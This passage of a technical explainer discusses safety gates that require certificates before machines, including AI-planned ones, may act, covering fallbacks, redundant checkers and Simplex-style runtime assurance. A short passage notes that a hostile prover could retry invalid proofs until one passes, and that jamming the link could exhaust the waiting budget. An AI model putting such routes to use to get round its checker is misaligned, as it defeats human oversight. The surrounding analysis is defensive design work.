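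| Airliner | Stopped on a runway | 20 minutes to 3 hours or more | At least one engine, flight controls, cabin pressure, navigation |
| Reactor with decay heat | Shut down and cooled | Seconds to stop the chain reaction; days or longer for the heat | Pumps or natural circulation, water, instruments |
| Infusion pump | For a painkiller, stopped with the line clamped; for a drug that holds up blood pressure, a second pump running | Seconds for the first; a minute or two for the second | Clamp and alarm; for the second drug, also the flow |
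| Walking robot | Sitting, kneeling or lying down | A few seconds | Joint motors, battery, balance control |

The train is the easiest case. Its brakes come on when air pressure is lost, so the failure itself starts the fallback, and the track keeps the train on course. Railways could therefore make "no permission, no movement" their default long before computers. A car can stop in its own lane, but it needs working steering to reach anywhere better. A multicopter has no similar partial fallback. If its motors cut out at 100 m, it hits the ground after about 4.5 seconds at more than 150 km/h, ignoring air resistance.

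Control rods stop a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products keep releasing heat, at first about 6% of full power and still around 0.5% after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat, 0.5% is 15 MW, which must be removed. A proof-gated plant controller that refused all other uncertified commands would therefore still need permission to cool the reactor.

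The pump's safe state depends on the drug, even when the hardware stays the same. Stopping a painkiller is usually harmless for a while, but too much of it can stop the patient's breathing. A drug that supports blood pressure may wear off within minutes of the pump stopping, and the patient may die. The pump can't select the correct safe state unless someone has specified which drug is in the syringe.

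Longer journeys to safety demand better equipment. Suppose that after a first failure the machine depends on surviving equipment that breaks down once in 10,000 hours on average. The chance that it breaks down before the machine gets to safety is roughly the travel time divided by 10,000 hours:

- car, 30 seconds: about 1 in 1.2 million
- airliner, 3 hours: about 1 in 3,300
- reactor, 3 days of cooling: about 1 in 140

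The amount of backup equipment that is ample for a car would be unacceptable for a nuclear reactor, so nuclear plants have several independent ways to cool the core.

### Stopping a robot

For robots and other machinery, the standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the actuators at once. The machine coasts to a halt, or mechanical brakes stop it.
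- Category 1 brings the machine to a halt under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. The rationale is that removing power makes the stop reliable, since a software error cannot restart a motor that has no power. Even category 0 works well for an arm bolted to a factory floor, if its joints have spring-applied brakes that engage when the current fails. The arm stops in place, and the main concern is whatever the gripper was holding.

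A walking robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture. Without them it behaves, at best, like a pole balanced on its end. For small angles, a pole whose mass sits at height h and which starts at rest with a lean θ₀ will after time t have a lean of

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where g is 9.81 m/s² and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With h = 1 m, a lean of 1° becomes 30° in about 1.3 seconds, and a lean of 5° gets there in 0.8. The pole is a generous comparison, because a robot's knees also fold when its motors go slack. An object dropped from 1 m lands in 0.45 seconds. Category 0 therefore turns a refused command into a heavy machine falling on whatever is beside it.

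Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves loads in warehouses. According to the company's undated article *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. When the robot lost communication with this controller, it fell. This created risks that, according to the article, nobody had accounted for. Agility next added a dedicated onboard safety computer and a category 1 stop, which also applies when the link drops.

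The first of these designs closely resembles a proof-gated device that gets its certificates by radio. An outside authority confirms that the robot is safe, and if the link fails, the robot's precautionary response makes it fall. The redesign moved the authority for stopping into the robot, where a radio fault could not cut it off. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the actuators now keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the on-board safety computer supports functions at performance level d, which in machinery standards means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

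Even so, a category 1 stop ends with the power off, so the robot must first get into a posture it can hold without power, which rules out standing. A category 2 stop would let it stand, but its safety would then depend indefinitely on the motors, the battery and the balance software. Agility did not regard the new stop as enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit in the field has worked behind physical barriers. The barriers change what counts as a safe state, because a fall in an empty cell breaks equipment but hurts nobody.

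The fifth generation is meant to do without them. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, detects people and moves out of the way, stops or sits down. In the company's video, it kneels when someone comes round a corner. The robot is responding to a nearby person rather than a missing certificate, but the low posture is the kind of safe state that a proof-gated walking robot would need, because it leaves little height to fall from and takes seconds to reach.

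China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which apply from April 2027, indicate how much has to keep running in those seconds. According to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) in 北京日报 (the *Beijing Daily*), the part on motion control requires the robot to update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second and to compute whole-body motion within 20 milliseconds. It recommends a control cycle of no more than 1 millisecond at each joint. E Lei, who works on standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting, told the newspaper that a humanoid can barely move below 200 updates a second.

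These rates limit where a designer can put the gate. If every joint command needed a fresh certificate, the prover would have to deliver a thousand a second for each joint, and a few late ones could make the robot fall. A gate higher up, which checks commands such as "step forward" or "lift the crate", can refuse a command while the balance controller keeps running. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robots, that slow task planning and rapid correction of contacts can coexist as long as their outputs stay consistent. But the balance controller then moves the joints without a certificate for each movement, so engineers must verify it in advance, as they would a backup controller.

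ISO is still drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", which is why category 0 is dangerous for them. The draft covers all significant hazards of these robots in workplaces closed to the public, and excludes homes, flying robots and road vehicles. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, open for comment by participating national bodies. According to the German standards institute DIN, a European version has been in preparation since January 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by the manufacturer Novanta, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives it a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028.

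Until then, Novanta notes, no standard exists for dynamically stable humanoids, and each manufacturer decides for itself what a proper stop is. Research has not filled the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found growing work on controllers that cope with hardware failures and falls, but also a lag between the technology and the safety standards researchers consider.

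### Three checkers instead of one

Fail-operational machines keep working after a fault mainly because they have redundancy, meaning spare components that can do the same job. In a proof-gated device, the checker is an obvious candidate for duplication. A checker can err by accepting a bad certificate or by refusing a good one. Suppose that each error has a probability of 0.01 and that different checkers err independently. A verified checker should do far better, but 0.01 keeps the arithmetic simple. The device's probability of making each error then depends on how many checkers must agree before it acts.

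| Rule for acting | Accepts a bad certificate | Refuses a good certificate |
|---|---|---|
| One checker accepts, with no others | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two accepts | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Both of two accept | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| At least two of three accept | 0.000298 | 0.000298 |
| All three accept | 0.000001 | 0.0297 |

With two checkers, a designer can only trade one error for the other. If both must accept, a bad certificate has to fool both, which happens with probability 0.01² = 0.0001, but a good one fails if either checker errs, with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Two out of three improves both at once. The vote goes wrong only if exactly two checkers err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

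3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

At ten good certificates a second, a single checker would wrongly refuse 360 an hour. Two checkers that must both agree would wrongly refuse 716, and the three-checker vote would refuse about 11. A designer who cares only about rejecting bad certificates, for example on a valve that holds back toxic gas, might still prefer unanimity and accept the extra refusals, as long as refusing a certificate leaves the plant safe.

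These figures are somewhat less reliable against a hostile prover, because it can try again. If each invalid certificate had an independent 0.000298 chance of being accepted, 10,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, and would take 17 minutes at ten attempts a second. The device should therefore ignore further proofs from a prover that has sent several invalid ones.

The assumption that the copies fail independently is more doubtful than the arithmetic. Three copies of the same program, given the same certificate, return the same answer. If a bug makes one accept a bad proof, the other two accept it as well, so the vote is wrong as often as a single copy would be. Copies protect against little besides random hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in one computer's memory.

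Engineers describe partial dependence with a factor β, the share of a component's errors that strike all the copies together, which they call common-cause failures. For an error probability p, the vote of three then fails with a probability of about

βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.00024, or about 0.0012. So when a tenth of the errors are shared, the vote's error probability is about four times the value in the table. Adding a fourth or fifth checker does not reduce the first term. At β = 1 the formula gives 0.01, the same as for a single checker.

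Having separate teams write the checkers would lower β, but by less than one might hope. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students independently wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Separately written checkers also test certificates against the same safety rule and the same model of the world. If the model leaves out cyclists, three checkers with no bugs will all accept a certificate for a path that hits one.

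Extra checkers also don't help when a certificate never arrives. Suppose the link loses 1% of certificates. The device then lacks a usable certificate 1.99% of the time with a single checker and 1.03% of the time with the vote of three. Even a thousand checkers could not bring this below 1%, because all of them would correctly refuse when there is no certificate to check.

Redundancy has to duplicate the part that fails. Adding a second link that also loses 1% of messages would cut the loss to 0.01% if the failures were independent, but two radios in the same tunnel lose signal together. A second prover helps if the first has crashed. It helps much less if the command is hard to prove, because both will struggle with it unless they search in different ways. However many checkers, links and provers there are, their results go to one voting circuit, which often controls a single set of brakes,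 and a fault at that stage defeats the redundancy before it.

### Choosing between the two designs

Fail-safe design has strong advantages when a safe state is close. The engineer has to show that one short manoeuvre works from every state the machine may be in, and that the machine can then stay put. The manoeuvre needs little equipment, and sometimes a spring or a weight can do it without software. Once the machine has stopped, the engineer has time to deal with the problem. In their review of contingency planning, Zheng and colleagues find that designers of automated vehicles mostly handle internal faults by detecting them and switching to a fallback prepared for each one. For uncertainty about what other road users will do, designers increasingly prefer planners that keep several courses of action open.

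Fail-operational design is more expensive and harder to prove safe than fail-safe design. Each component the machine needs to reach a safe state must have a spare or be reliable enough not to need one. Spares need their own power and wiring so that a single fault doesn't disable them along with the originals. Someone must also prove that the changeover works while the machine is moving and that the machine stays safe afterwards in any conditions it meets, which is much harder than proving that it stops. The extra parts also add more possible failures. An airliner over the ocean still needs fail-operational design because its nearest safe state may be three hours away.

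Most machines in the comparison need some fail-safe and some fail-operational design. In Stolte and colleagues' survey, several authors use "fail-operational" for a system that keeps its core function only until it reaches a defined state. This limited version is much cheaper than full fail-operational design because the spare equipment can do less and has to last only seconds or minutes. For example, a car's second steering motor only has to get the car to the hard shoulder, not finish the trip.

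Degraded operation particularly suits a proof-gated device because the device will often lack a valid certificate, usually for harmless reasons. The car in the earlier example needs 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s, but only a quarter of that, 4.7 m, from half the speed. Slowing down therefore brings the car closer to its safe state. It also makes the next certificate easier to get, because the prover has to prove a shorter stretch of road clear. If certificates resume, the car has lost a few seconds, and if they don't, it has already done most of the stop. A walking robot can similarly keep its motors on while it shortens its steps and lowers its body, until sitting down is a small movement and cutting the power is harmless.

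## Proving the fallback before it is needed

A car that slows down or pulls over when certificates stop arriving needs some assurance that the manoeuvre will work from wherever the car is. It needs that assurance in advance, because whatever stopped one proof may also stop the next. The main technical answer is to obtain the proof one step early. The device accepts a command only if the certificate also shows that a backup controller can still bring the machine to a safe state after the device executes the command. If the next certificate is missing, late or rejected, the device runs the backup it has already checked.

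This rule also deals with the blocked brakes. The gate can pass the backup's commands without a fresh certificate because the last valid certificate covered them.

### From Simplex to black-box simplex

Lui Sha set out the basis of this rule in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify, with a simple, verified backup controller. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the control laws of the older 747.

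*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a form of Simplex in which the advanced controller can be a neural network, a large program or a human pilot, and the handover is abrupt. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance follows this pattern. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adapts Simplex to machines made of many components and derives each component's switching rule from assumptions about its surroundings.

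Before the machine first moves, Simplex requires engineers to prove that the backup works from every state in its region and to describe that region in a form the decision module can test quickly. If the machine's dynamics and limits are linear, a standard calculation does both. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems, which include most vehicles.

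One solution is to check the backup while the machine is running. At each step, the backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the command the advanced controller wants and ends in a state the machine can hold forever. The decision module checks this sequence from the machine's current state and stores it if it passes. Because the module checks the actual sequence, the backup controller can be a neural network, and it can even be wrong. Engineers need to trust only the decision module and its model of the machine.

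This is very close to a proof-gated device, except that the decision module does all the checking itself by simulating or bounding the machine's motion, as the online verifiers for driverless cars do. A proof-gated device would also have to store the backup on board, since it couldn't reach a backup on the prover's computer if the link failed.

David Dalrymple described the same scheme in 2024, in footnote 9 of the first thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which he directed. Before every action, the verifier must certify that a backup controller would still be "very likely" able to stabilise the machine in a safe region afterwards, which is the backup's only goal. If certification "fails or runs out of time", the system switches to the backup it certified at the previous step. Dalrymple adds that a proof by induction can certify the whole arrangement.

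### The algorithm and its proof

Call a sequence of commands valid from a state if it keeps the machine safe, whatever disturbances the model allows, and ends in a final set of states in which the machine can remain indefinitely by repeating the last command. The device then works as follows:

1. It starts with a stored backup that is valid from its starting state.
2. The planner proposes a command u. The prover sends a new backup b, with a certificate that u followed by b is valid from the present state.
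3. The checker tests the certificate, and gives up at the deadline if it has not finished.
4. If the certificate passes, the device executes u and stores b in place of the old backup.
5. Otherwise, the device executes the first command of the old backup and keeps the rest. If only one command is left, the device repeats it.
6. The device returns to step 2, and resumes the planner's commands as soon as a certificate passes.

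The claim to prove is that at every step the device holds a backup that is valid from its current state.

- **Starting state.** The claim is true by assumption. For a parked car, the backup is a single command, "keep the brake on".
- **Accepted command.** The certificate showed that u followed by b is valid. Once the device has executed u, b is therefore valid from any state in which the machine may now be.
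- **Failed check.** The old backup was valid, so after its first command the remainder is valid too.
- **Final set.** The backup runs out only when the machine is in the final set, and repeating the last command keeps it there.

By induction, the claim holds at every step. Every command the device executes belongs to a valid sequence, so the machine never enters an unsafe state.

This argument does not depend on how good the planner or the prover is, or on why a check failed. A device that cannot tell a dropped link from a flawed proof is as safe as one that can, though it may waste time on the wrong remedy.

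The final set turns a check over a few seconds into a guarantee without a time limit. Without it, the backup could end while the machine was still moving. The machine must also be able to stay in the set indefinitely, which rules out hovering on a battery.

A decision module that rejects everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, which they call transparency. The advanced controller's command runs at every step if three conditions hold: the advanced controller proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, the backup controller finds a valid sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every valid sequence. The last two conditions amount to completeness, which real provers lack, so a real device will sometimes fall back needlessly.

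A check cut off by the deadline in step 3 can still give a result, although a more pessimistic one than a finished check would give. The computing load of a driverless car varies with the number of road users around it, so Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, first compute a quick, cautious answer from a coarse model and refine it while time remains.

Dalrymple's "very likely" weakens the induction somewhat. If each fallback fails with probability at most ε, the probability of at least one failure in n fallbacks is at most nε. On the Munich drive that Pek and Althoff analysed, the verifier would have started about 260 fallbacks an hour. If ε is one in a million, that allows up to one failure in about 3,800 hours of driving. The actual failure rate would probably be lower, because most of those fallbacks would have ended within a second or two, but a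 certificate with a very low failure probability per step can still be too weak for a fleet.

### The 20.25 m rule

The car from the earlier examples travels at 15 m/s, needs 18.75 m to stop and asks for a new certificate every 0.1 seconds. A command to hold its speed for 0.1 seconds takes it 1.5 m further, after which it must still be able to stop. The device therefore accepts the command only if the road ahead is provably free for at least

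1.5 + 18.75 = 20.25 m

Suppose that the sensors can prove 22 m free, and that a parked lorry stands just beyond.

| Time | Provably free road | Road needed to hold speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 22.0 m | 20.25 m | Accept |
| 0.1 s | 20.5 m | 20.25 m | Accept |
| 0.2 s | 19.0 m | 20.25 m | Refuse and brake |

The car stops 0.25 m short of the lorry. If the certificate at 0.1 seconds had not arrived, the car would have braked then and stopped 1.75 m short. It can brake in either case without a new proof.

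If the lorry drives off just after the car starts to brake, and the next certificate passes, the fallback lasts only 0.1 seconds. In that time the car slows from 15 to 14.4 m/s, or by about 2 km/h.

Different commands need different amounts of road. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds would require 20.76 m, because the car would be going faster when it had to brake, while slowing at 2 m/s² would require 19.74 m. With 20 m of free road, the prover can certify only the slowing command. The car also needs more road if the sensor data behind the certificate is old. If the data is 0.1 seconds old when the command starts, the car has already travelled another 1.5 m and needs 21.75 m.

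A stretch of road counts as free only if it stays free for the whole manoeuvre, which lasts 2.6 seconds including the new command. An empty stretch does not count if somebody could step into it during that time.

### Fail-safe trajectories in traffic

Pek and Althoff apply the same principle to a full-size car, but attach the backup later. The car's ordinary planner produces a comfortable path based on what other drivers will probably do. The verifier computes everywhere other road users could legally go. Those regions grow quickly with time, so the later part of a planned path often enters one even though nobody is likely to be there.

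The verifier looks for the path's time-to-react, the last moment at which the car could leave the path and still avoid a collision. It keeps the path up to that moment, rather than rejecting all of it, and adds a fail-safe trajectory that starts there. This trajectory ends in what Pek and Althoff call an invariably safe set, such as a standstill in a suitable area, where the car can remain free of collisions indefinitely. The car may execute only the combined path. If the next verification succeeds before the time-to-react, the car does not use the fail-safe trajectory, and the occupants don't notice it.

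Pek and Althoff find these trajectories using convex optimisation, a class of problems for which computers can quickly find the best solution. They plan steering and speed separately, which can fail when a car must coordinate the two carefully, so they restrict the backup to simple evasive manoeuvres. They designed the method for planners that replan at least 20 times a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each check. They tested it in a BMW 7 Series on deliberately bad plans, including random steering and acceleration.

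The unjustified interventions on the Munich drive would have been brief, but that result comes from a recording, so it doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to a car that kept slowing down.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every driving-software module that requests control of the car, for instance to change lanes or park, to supply both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. A verifier then tests the fail-safe trajectory against worst-case predictions of where other road users could be. A proof-gated device could require the same of its planner, which usually has more information about possible ways out of its own plan than a separate prover does.

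### Robots and aircraft with faulty controllers

Mehmood and colleagues tested black-box simplex in simulation, with controllers they knew to be unreliable. In the first case study, robots start around a circle and each heads for the opposite side, so their paths cross in the middle. Both controllers solve an optimisation problem every 0.3 seconds, and the researchers cut the computation short so that some answers would be unsafe. The backup controller sends the robots away from the centre. A sequence passes if the robots stay at least 1.7 units apart and end up on straight paths that never cross.

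With 12 robots, the decision module rejected the new proposal 10 times and used the stored sequence instead. All 12 robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In a test with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues also allowed for sensor errors or disturbances to the robots' motion. The check then took about 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop, less than 1% of the time between commands.

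The second case study uses a detailed model of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other at about 246 m/s, with a new command every two seconds. The backup controller is a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. The decision module requires a separation of 457 m.

With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 53 m of each other, while the closest approach under black-box simplex was 488 m. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 1,628 m apart, compared with 488 m under black-box simplex, and sent them on longer detours. The added check shortened the detours because it let the aircraft fly their intended course until the backup was about to become invalid. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone led to a collision, while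 black-box simplex kept to the limit with 15 cm to spare.

A gust could use up that 15 cm margin, because the aircraft check simulates a single course of events and makes no allowance for wind. The simulation may also be too slow. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single laptop would take about 16 seconds to simulate one minute of flight for all 15, but the next command is due after two seconds. A real system would need faster code or more processors, or it would rely on stored backups most of the time.

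### Searching for a later switch

The 20.25 m rule checks whether the car can stop right after the next command, but carrying on is sometimes safe even when the car can't. A car halfway across a railway level crossing has no acceptable place to stop, but there may be one on the far side. A rule based only on an immediate stop would prevent the car from crossing. The device could safely allow it to cross if the certificate covered the entire crossing and a stop beyond it.

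*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) presents an algorithm for checking a fallback before it is needed. (It is unrelated to the AI gatekeepers of the ARIA programme.) The algorithm simulates the machine following its main controller for a trial period and then switching to the backup, and looks for the longest trial period for which the combined path passes the check. Agrawal and colleagues proved that checking over a short horizon keeps the machine safe for all future time. They tested the algorithm in a simulated firefighting mission and on a real quadrotor that had to detect obstacles as it flew.

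*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with two alternatives in simulation. Model predictive shielding checks a single switching time, immediately after the next step, so it corresponds to the 20.25 m rule. Backup control barrier functions (backup CBF) change the main controller's command only as much as needed to keep the backup available, without ever switching, much as the F-16 software tested by Singletary and colleagues blends two commands.

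In the first scenario, a robot has to travel along a corridor to a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup is to hide in a pocket at the side. In the second, a car drives along a clear lane of a five-lane road. Its backup is to move to another empty lane, but a vehicle occupies the lane in between. The table gives averages over five trials.

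| Method | Corridor: steps left to the main controller | Corridor: goal reached | Corridor: computing time | Road: steps left to the main controller | Road: computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, trials run in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.3 ms | 100% | 3.0 ms |

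All the computing times were well below the interval between updates, which was 100 milliseconds in the corridor and 50 on the road. On the road, the first two methods changed lanes unnecessarily. The car's own lane was clear, but they switched to the backup because it was about to become unavailable.

Five trials per scenario are too few to show how large gatekeeper's advantage would be elsewhere, but its direction follows from how the two methods work. Gatekeeper accepts the main controller in every state where model predictive shielding does, because the switching times it searches include the single one that shielding tests. Gatekeeper can lose most of its advantage if it searches too short a period or tests too few switching times. The advantage also depends on the backup. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, derive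 bounds on how far the resulting path can fall short of the best one, and examine how the choice of backup affects that shortfall.

A proof-gated device could adopt the idea only if its planner committed to commands in advance. The main controllers in these simulations follow fixed rules, so gatekeeper can predict their commands several seconds ahead, but an AI planner may change its plan. To get a certificate for the level crossing, the planner would have to commit to its commands for the whole crossing, and the device would store them as part of the backup. The planner could still replace them with better ones later if the new ones also passed the check.

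### Wrong models and lawless drivers

The induction proves safety only within a model. The main command and the backup usually rely on the same model and the same sensors, so a single error can invalidate both. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 6. It starts its backup as planned with 18.75 m left, but hits the lorry at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h), even though every certificate passed.

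Researchers state such assumptions openly. The guarantee in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) applies to static surroundings and to sensors that work perfectly within their range. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* separates predicting the world from responding to the prediction, and its proof covers only the response. The problem persists in newer designs that use large AI models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) put a Simplex-style layer around such machines, and warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into the world model that formal reasoning depends on. They want perception software to report "unknown" when it cannot be sure.

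One remedy is to base the backup on weaker assumptions than the main controller's. If the designer certifies the car's backup for braking at 3 m/s², the car with 20.25 m of free road may drive at up to 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) instead of 15 m/s, and it can stop on the wet road. Verification can also allow for measurement errors, as it does in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* by Pek, Koschi and Althoff. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis also proposes monitoring for departures from the model, which would let a car that detects its wheels slipping slow down before it needs the longer stopping distance. A separate sensor for the backup would help as well. None of these measures protects a cyclist whom the model leaves out.

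Assumptions about other people are harder to make safe. A person running at 3 m/s covers 7.8 m in the 2.6 seconds the car needs. If the proof allowed for everything a pedestrian could physically do, a car on an ordinary city street would almost never get a certificate at 54 km/h. Pek and Althoff therefore assume that road users obey traffic law, although their predictions can adapt to an individual seen breaking it. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

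Stronger assumptions about other drivers reduce false alarms but also weaken protection. Adding the missing right-of-way rules to the model should remove most of the false alarms on the Munich drive, but each proof would then depend on another driver giving way. Whoever writes the safety rule for a proof-gated device has to choose these assumptions explicitly, because the checker will apply whatever the rule contains.

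### When the backup causes a crash or does not exist

A fail-safe manoeuvre can satisfy the safety rule and still lead to a collision. Suppose a car is following 10 m behind a proof-gated car at the same speed when the proof-gated car brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of 9 m/s (32 km/h). The law would generally blame the driver behind for following too closely, and the manoeuvre would count as correct under a proof of legal safety.

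Braking more gently, at the 4 m/s² that *Tackling Occlusions* uses, reduces the difference in speed at impact to about 3.7 m/s (13 km/h). But the car then needs 28.1 m to stop, so each certificate must cover 29.6 m of free road instead of 20.25 m. Another option is to include the traffic behind in the safety rule and store both a gentle backup and a hard one. The device would use the hard one only if the gentle one were no longer valid. Starting the backup as late as possible, as Pek and Althoff do, reduces unnecessary braking but leaves less room to brake gently when braking is necessary.

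Some states have no backup. If every possible manoeuvre from a state ends in a crash, engineers call it an inevitable collision state. The induction proves that the machine will avoid states with no backup, but only if it starts outside them, which matters whenever a device takes over while already moving. If a driver switches on the proof gate at 15 m/s, the car has no stored backup, so it should leave the driver in control until the first certificate passes.

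Outside events can also put a machine in such a state, for example when a tyre bursts or a child runs out from a place where the model included no people. No certificate is then possible. The device should still act, because in the wet-road example above, braking at even half the expected rate removed half of the car's energy before the impact. Designers can prepare and test this last resort in advance, but they cannot prove it safe.

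Failing to find a new fallback is much less serious than having no fallback at all. When the optimiser failed to produce a new fail-safe plan on the Munich drive, the previous plan remained valid, so the car could still have used a proven fallback.

### Safe but stuck

A more cautious model costs performance even when the backup never runs. If the car must assume that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, it has to keep 20.25 m behind it. If the model limits that vehicle's braking to 8 m/s², the vehicle needs at least 14.06 m to stop from the same speed, and the necessary gap shrinks to

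20.25 − 14.06 ≈ 6.2 m

The shorter gap would let far more cars use the road, but the proof would fail if the vehicle ahead hit something and stopped more abruptly than its brakes allow.

Planners can recover some of the lost performance by preparing for several outcomes. In Zheng and colleagues' review of contingency planning, one type of planner stops conservatively once another car has cut in. The other type follows a path that works whether or not the other car cuts in, and chooses a branch only once it is clear which will happen. For a proof-gated car, the second approach would require certifying each branch, which would add to the prover's workload.

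Repeated fallbacks can prevent a machine from finishing its task. In the corridor simulated by Kim and colleagues, the two less flexible methods made the robot retreat into the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. The robot never hit anything, but it also never reached the goal, even though model predictive shielding left the main controller in charge for more than half of the steps. Counting interventions is therefore not enough to measure how much a fallback hinders the task.

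Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured mission success directly. In their simulation, a car has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. They gave the car faulty high-level commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint, and ran each safety method 108 times. Without any safety method, 44% of the missions succeeded. A Simplex-style monitor that checked only driving safety intervened an average of 1.4 times per run, and the success rate was also 44%. With another collision-avoidance method, which intervened about 50 times per run, the success rate was 40%, a difference within the margin of error.

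Their own monitor predicts both whether a command is safe and whether the car can still complete the mission after it. It raised the success rate to 73%, with 5.4 fallbacks per run and 0.08 milliseconds of computing per step. The monitor only moderately resembles a proof-gated device, because it predicts rather than proves and more than a quarter of the missions still failed.

The result shows why the two kinds of check need different responses. A command that would cause a crash must never reach the actuators, but one that wastes fuel only means the planner should find a better plan. A proof-gated device could test the mission before the planner requests a certificate. A route that failed the test would then use some computing time but would not make the car brake.

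## How long a device can wait for a certificate

A device can sometimes wait past the first missed certificate before starting its certified fallback. If a car's last valid certificate covered more road than the car needs to stop, the car can keep driving over the extra road while it waits for the next certificate. Its waiting budget is how long it can do this before it must start its fallback.

Suppose that the car in the earlier examples is travelling at 15 m/s and that its last certificate covered 40 m of clear road. It needs 18.75 m to stop, so it can drive the other 21.25 m at a constant speed:

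(40 − 18.75) / 15 ≈ 1.4 s

With a certificate due every 0.1 seconds, the car can miss thirteen without braking. When it misses the fourteenth, it has 19 m of the clear stretch left. It would need 20.25 m to hold its speed for another 0.1 seconds and then stop, so it must brake immediately. It stops 0.25 m before the end of the stretch.

The last certificate must cover both the wait and the stop, so the road has to stay clear for 1.4 seconds of driving and 2.5 seconds of braking, or 3.9 seconds in all. A longer wait is harder to prove safe because other road users can move further in that time.

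For a clear distance d, a speed v and a braking rate a, the budget is

T = d/v − v/(2a)

Higher speed reduces both parts of this expression, because a faster car uses up the clear road sooner and needs more of it to stop. The table gives the budget and, in brackets, the missed certificate at which the car must brake.

| Speed | 25 m clear | 40 m clear | 60 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.7 s (16th) | 3.2 s (31st) | 5.2 s (51st) |
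| 15 m/s | 0.4 s (4th) | 1.4 s (14th) | 2.8 s (27th) |
| 20 m/s | None | 0.3 s (3rd) | 1.3 s (13th) |

On a wet road, the car can brake at only 3 m/s². At 15 m/s with 40 m of clear road ahead, the budget falls from 1.4 seconds to 0.17 seconds, so the car must brake at the first missed certificate.

Letting the car wait 1.4 seconds for a certificate removes most of the needless stops estimated earlier. The prover in that example left about 400 commands an hour unproved, but a single failure would no longer make the car brake. Failures tend to cluster, though fourteen in a row would almost never happen if they were independent. A dropped link blocks every certificate until it recovers, and commands at a crowded junction can stay hard to prove for several seconds. The designer therefore needs to know how long interruptions last, and an attacker who jams the link can make one last longer than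 any wait the designer allows.

### Malik's temporal contracts

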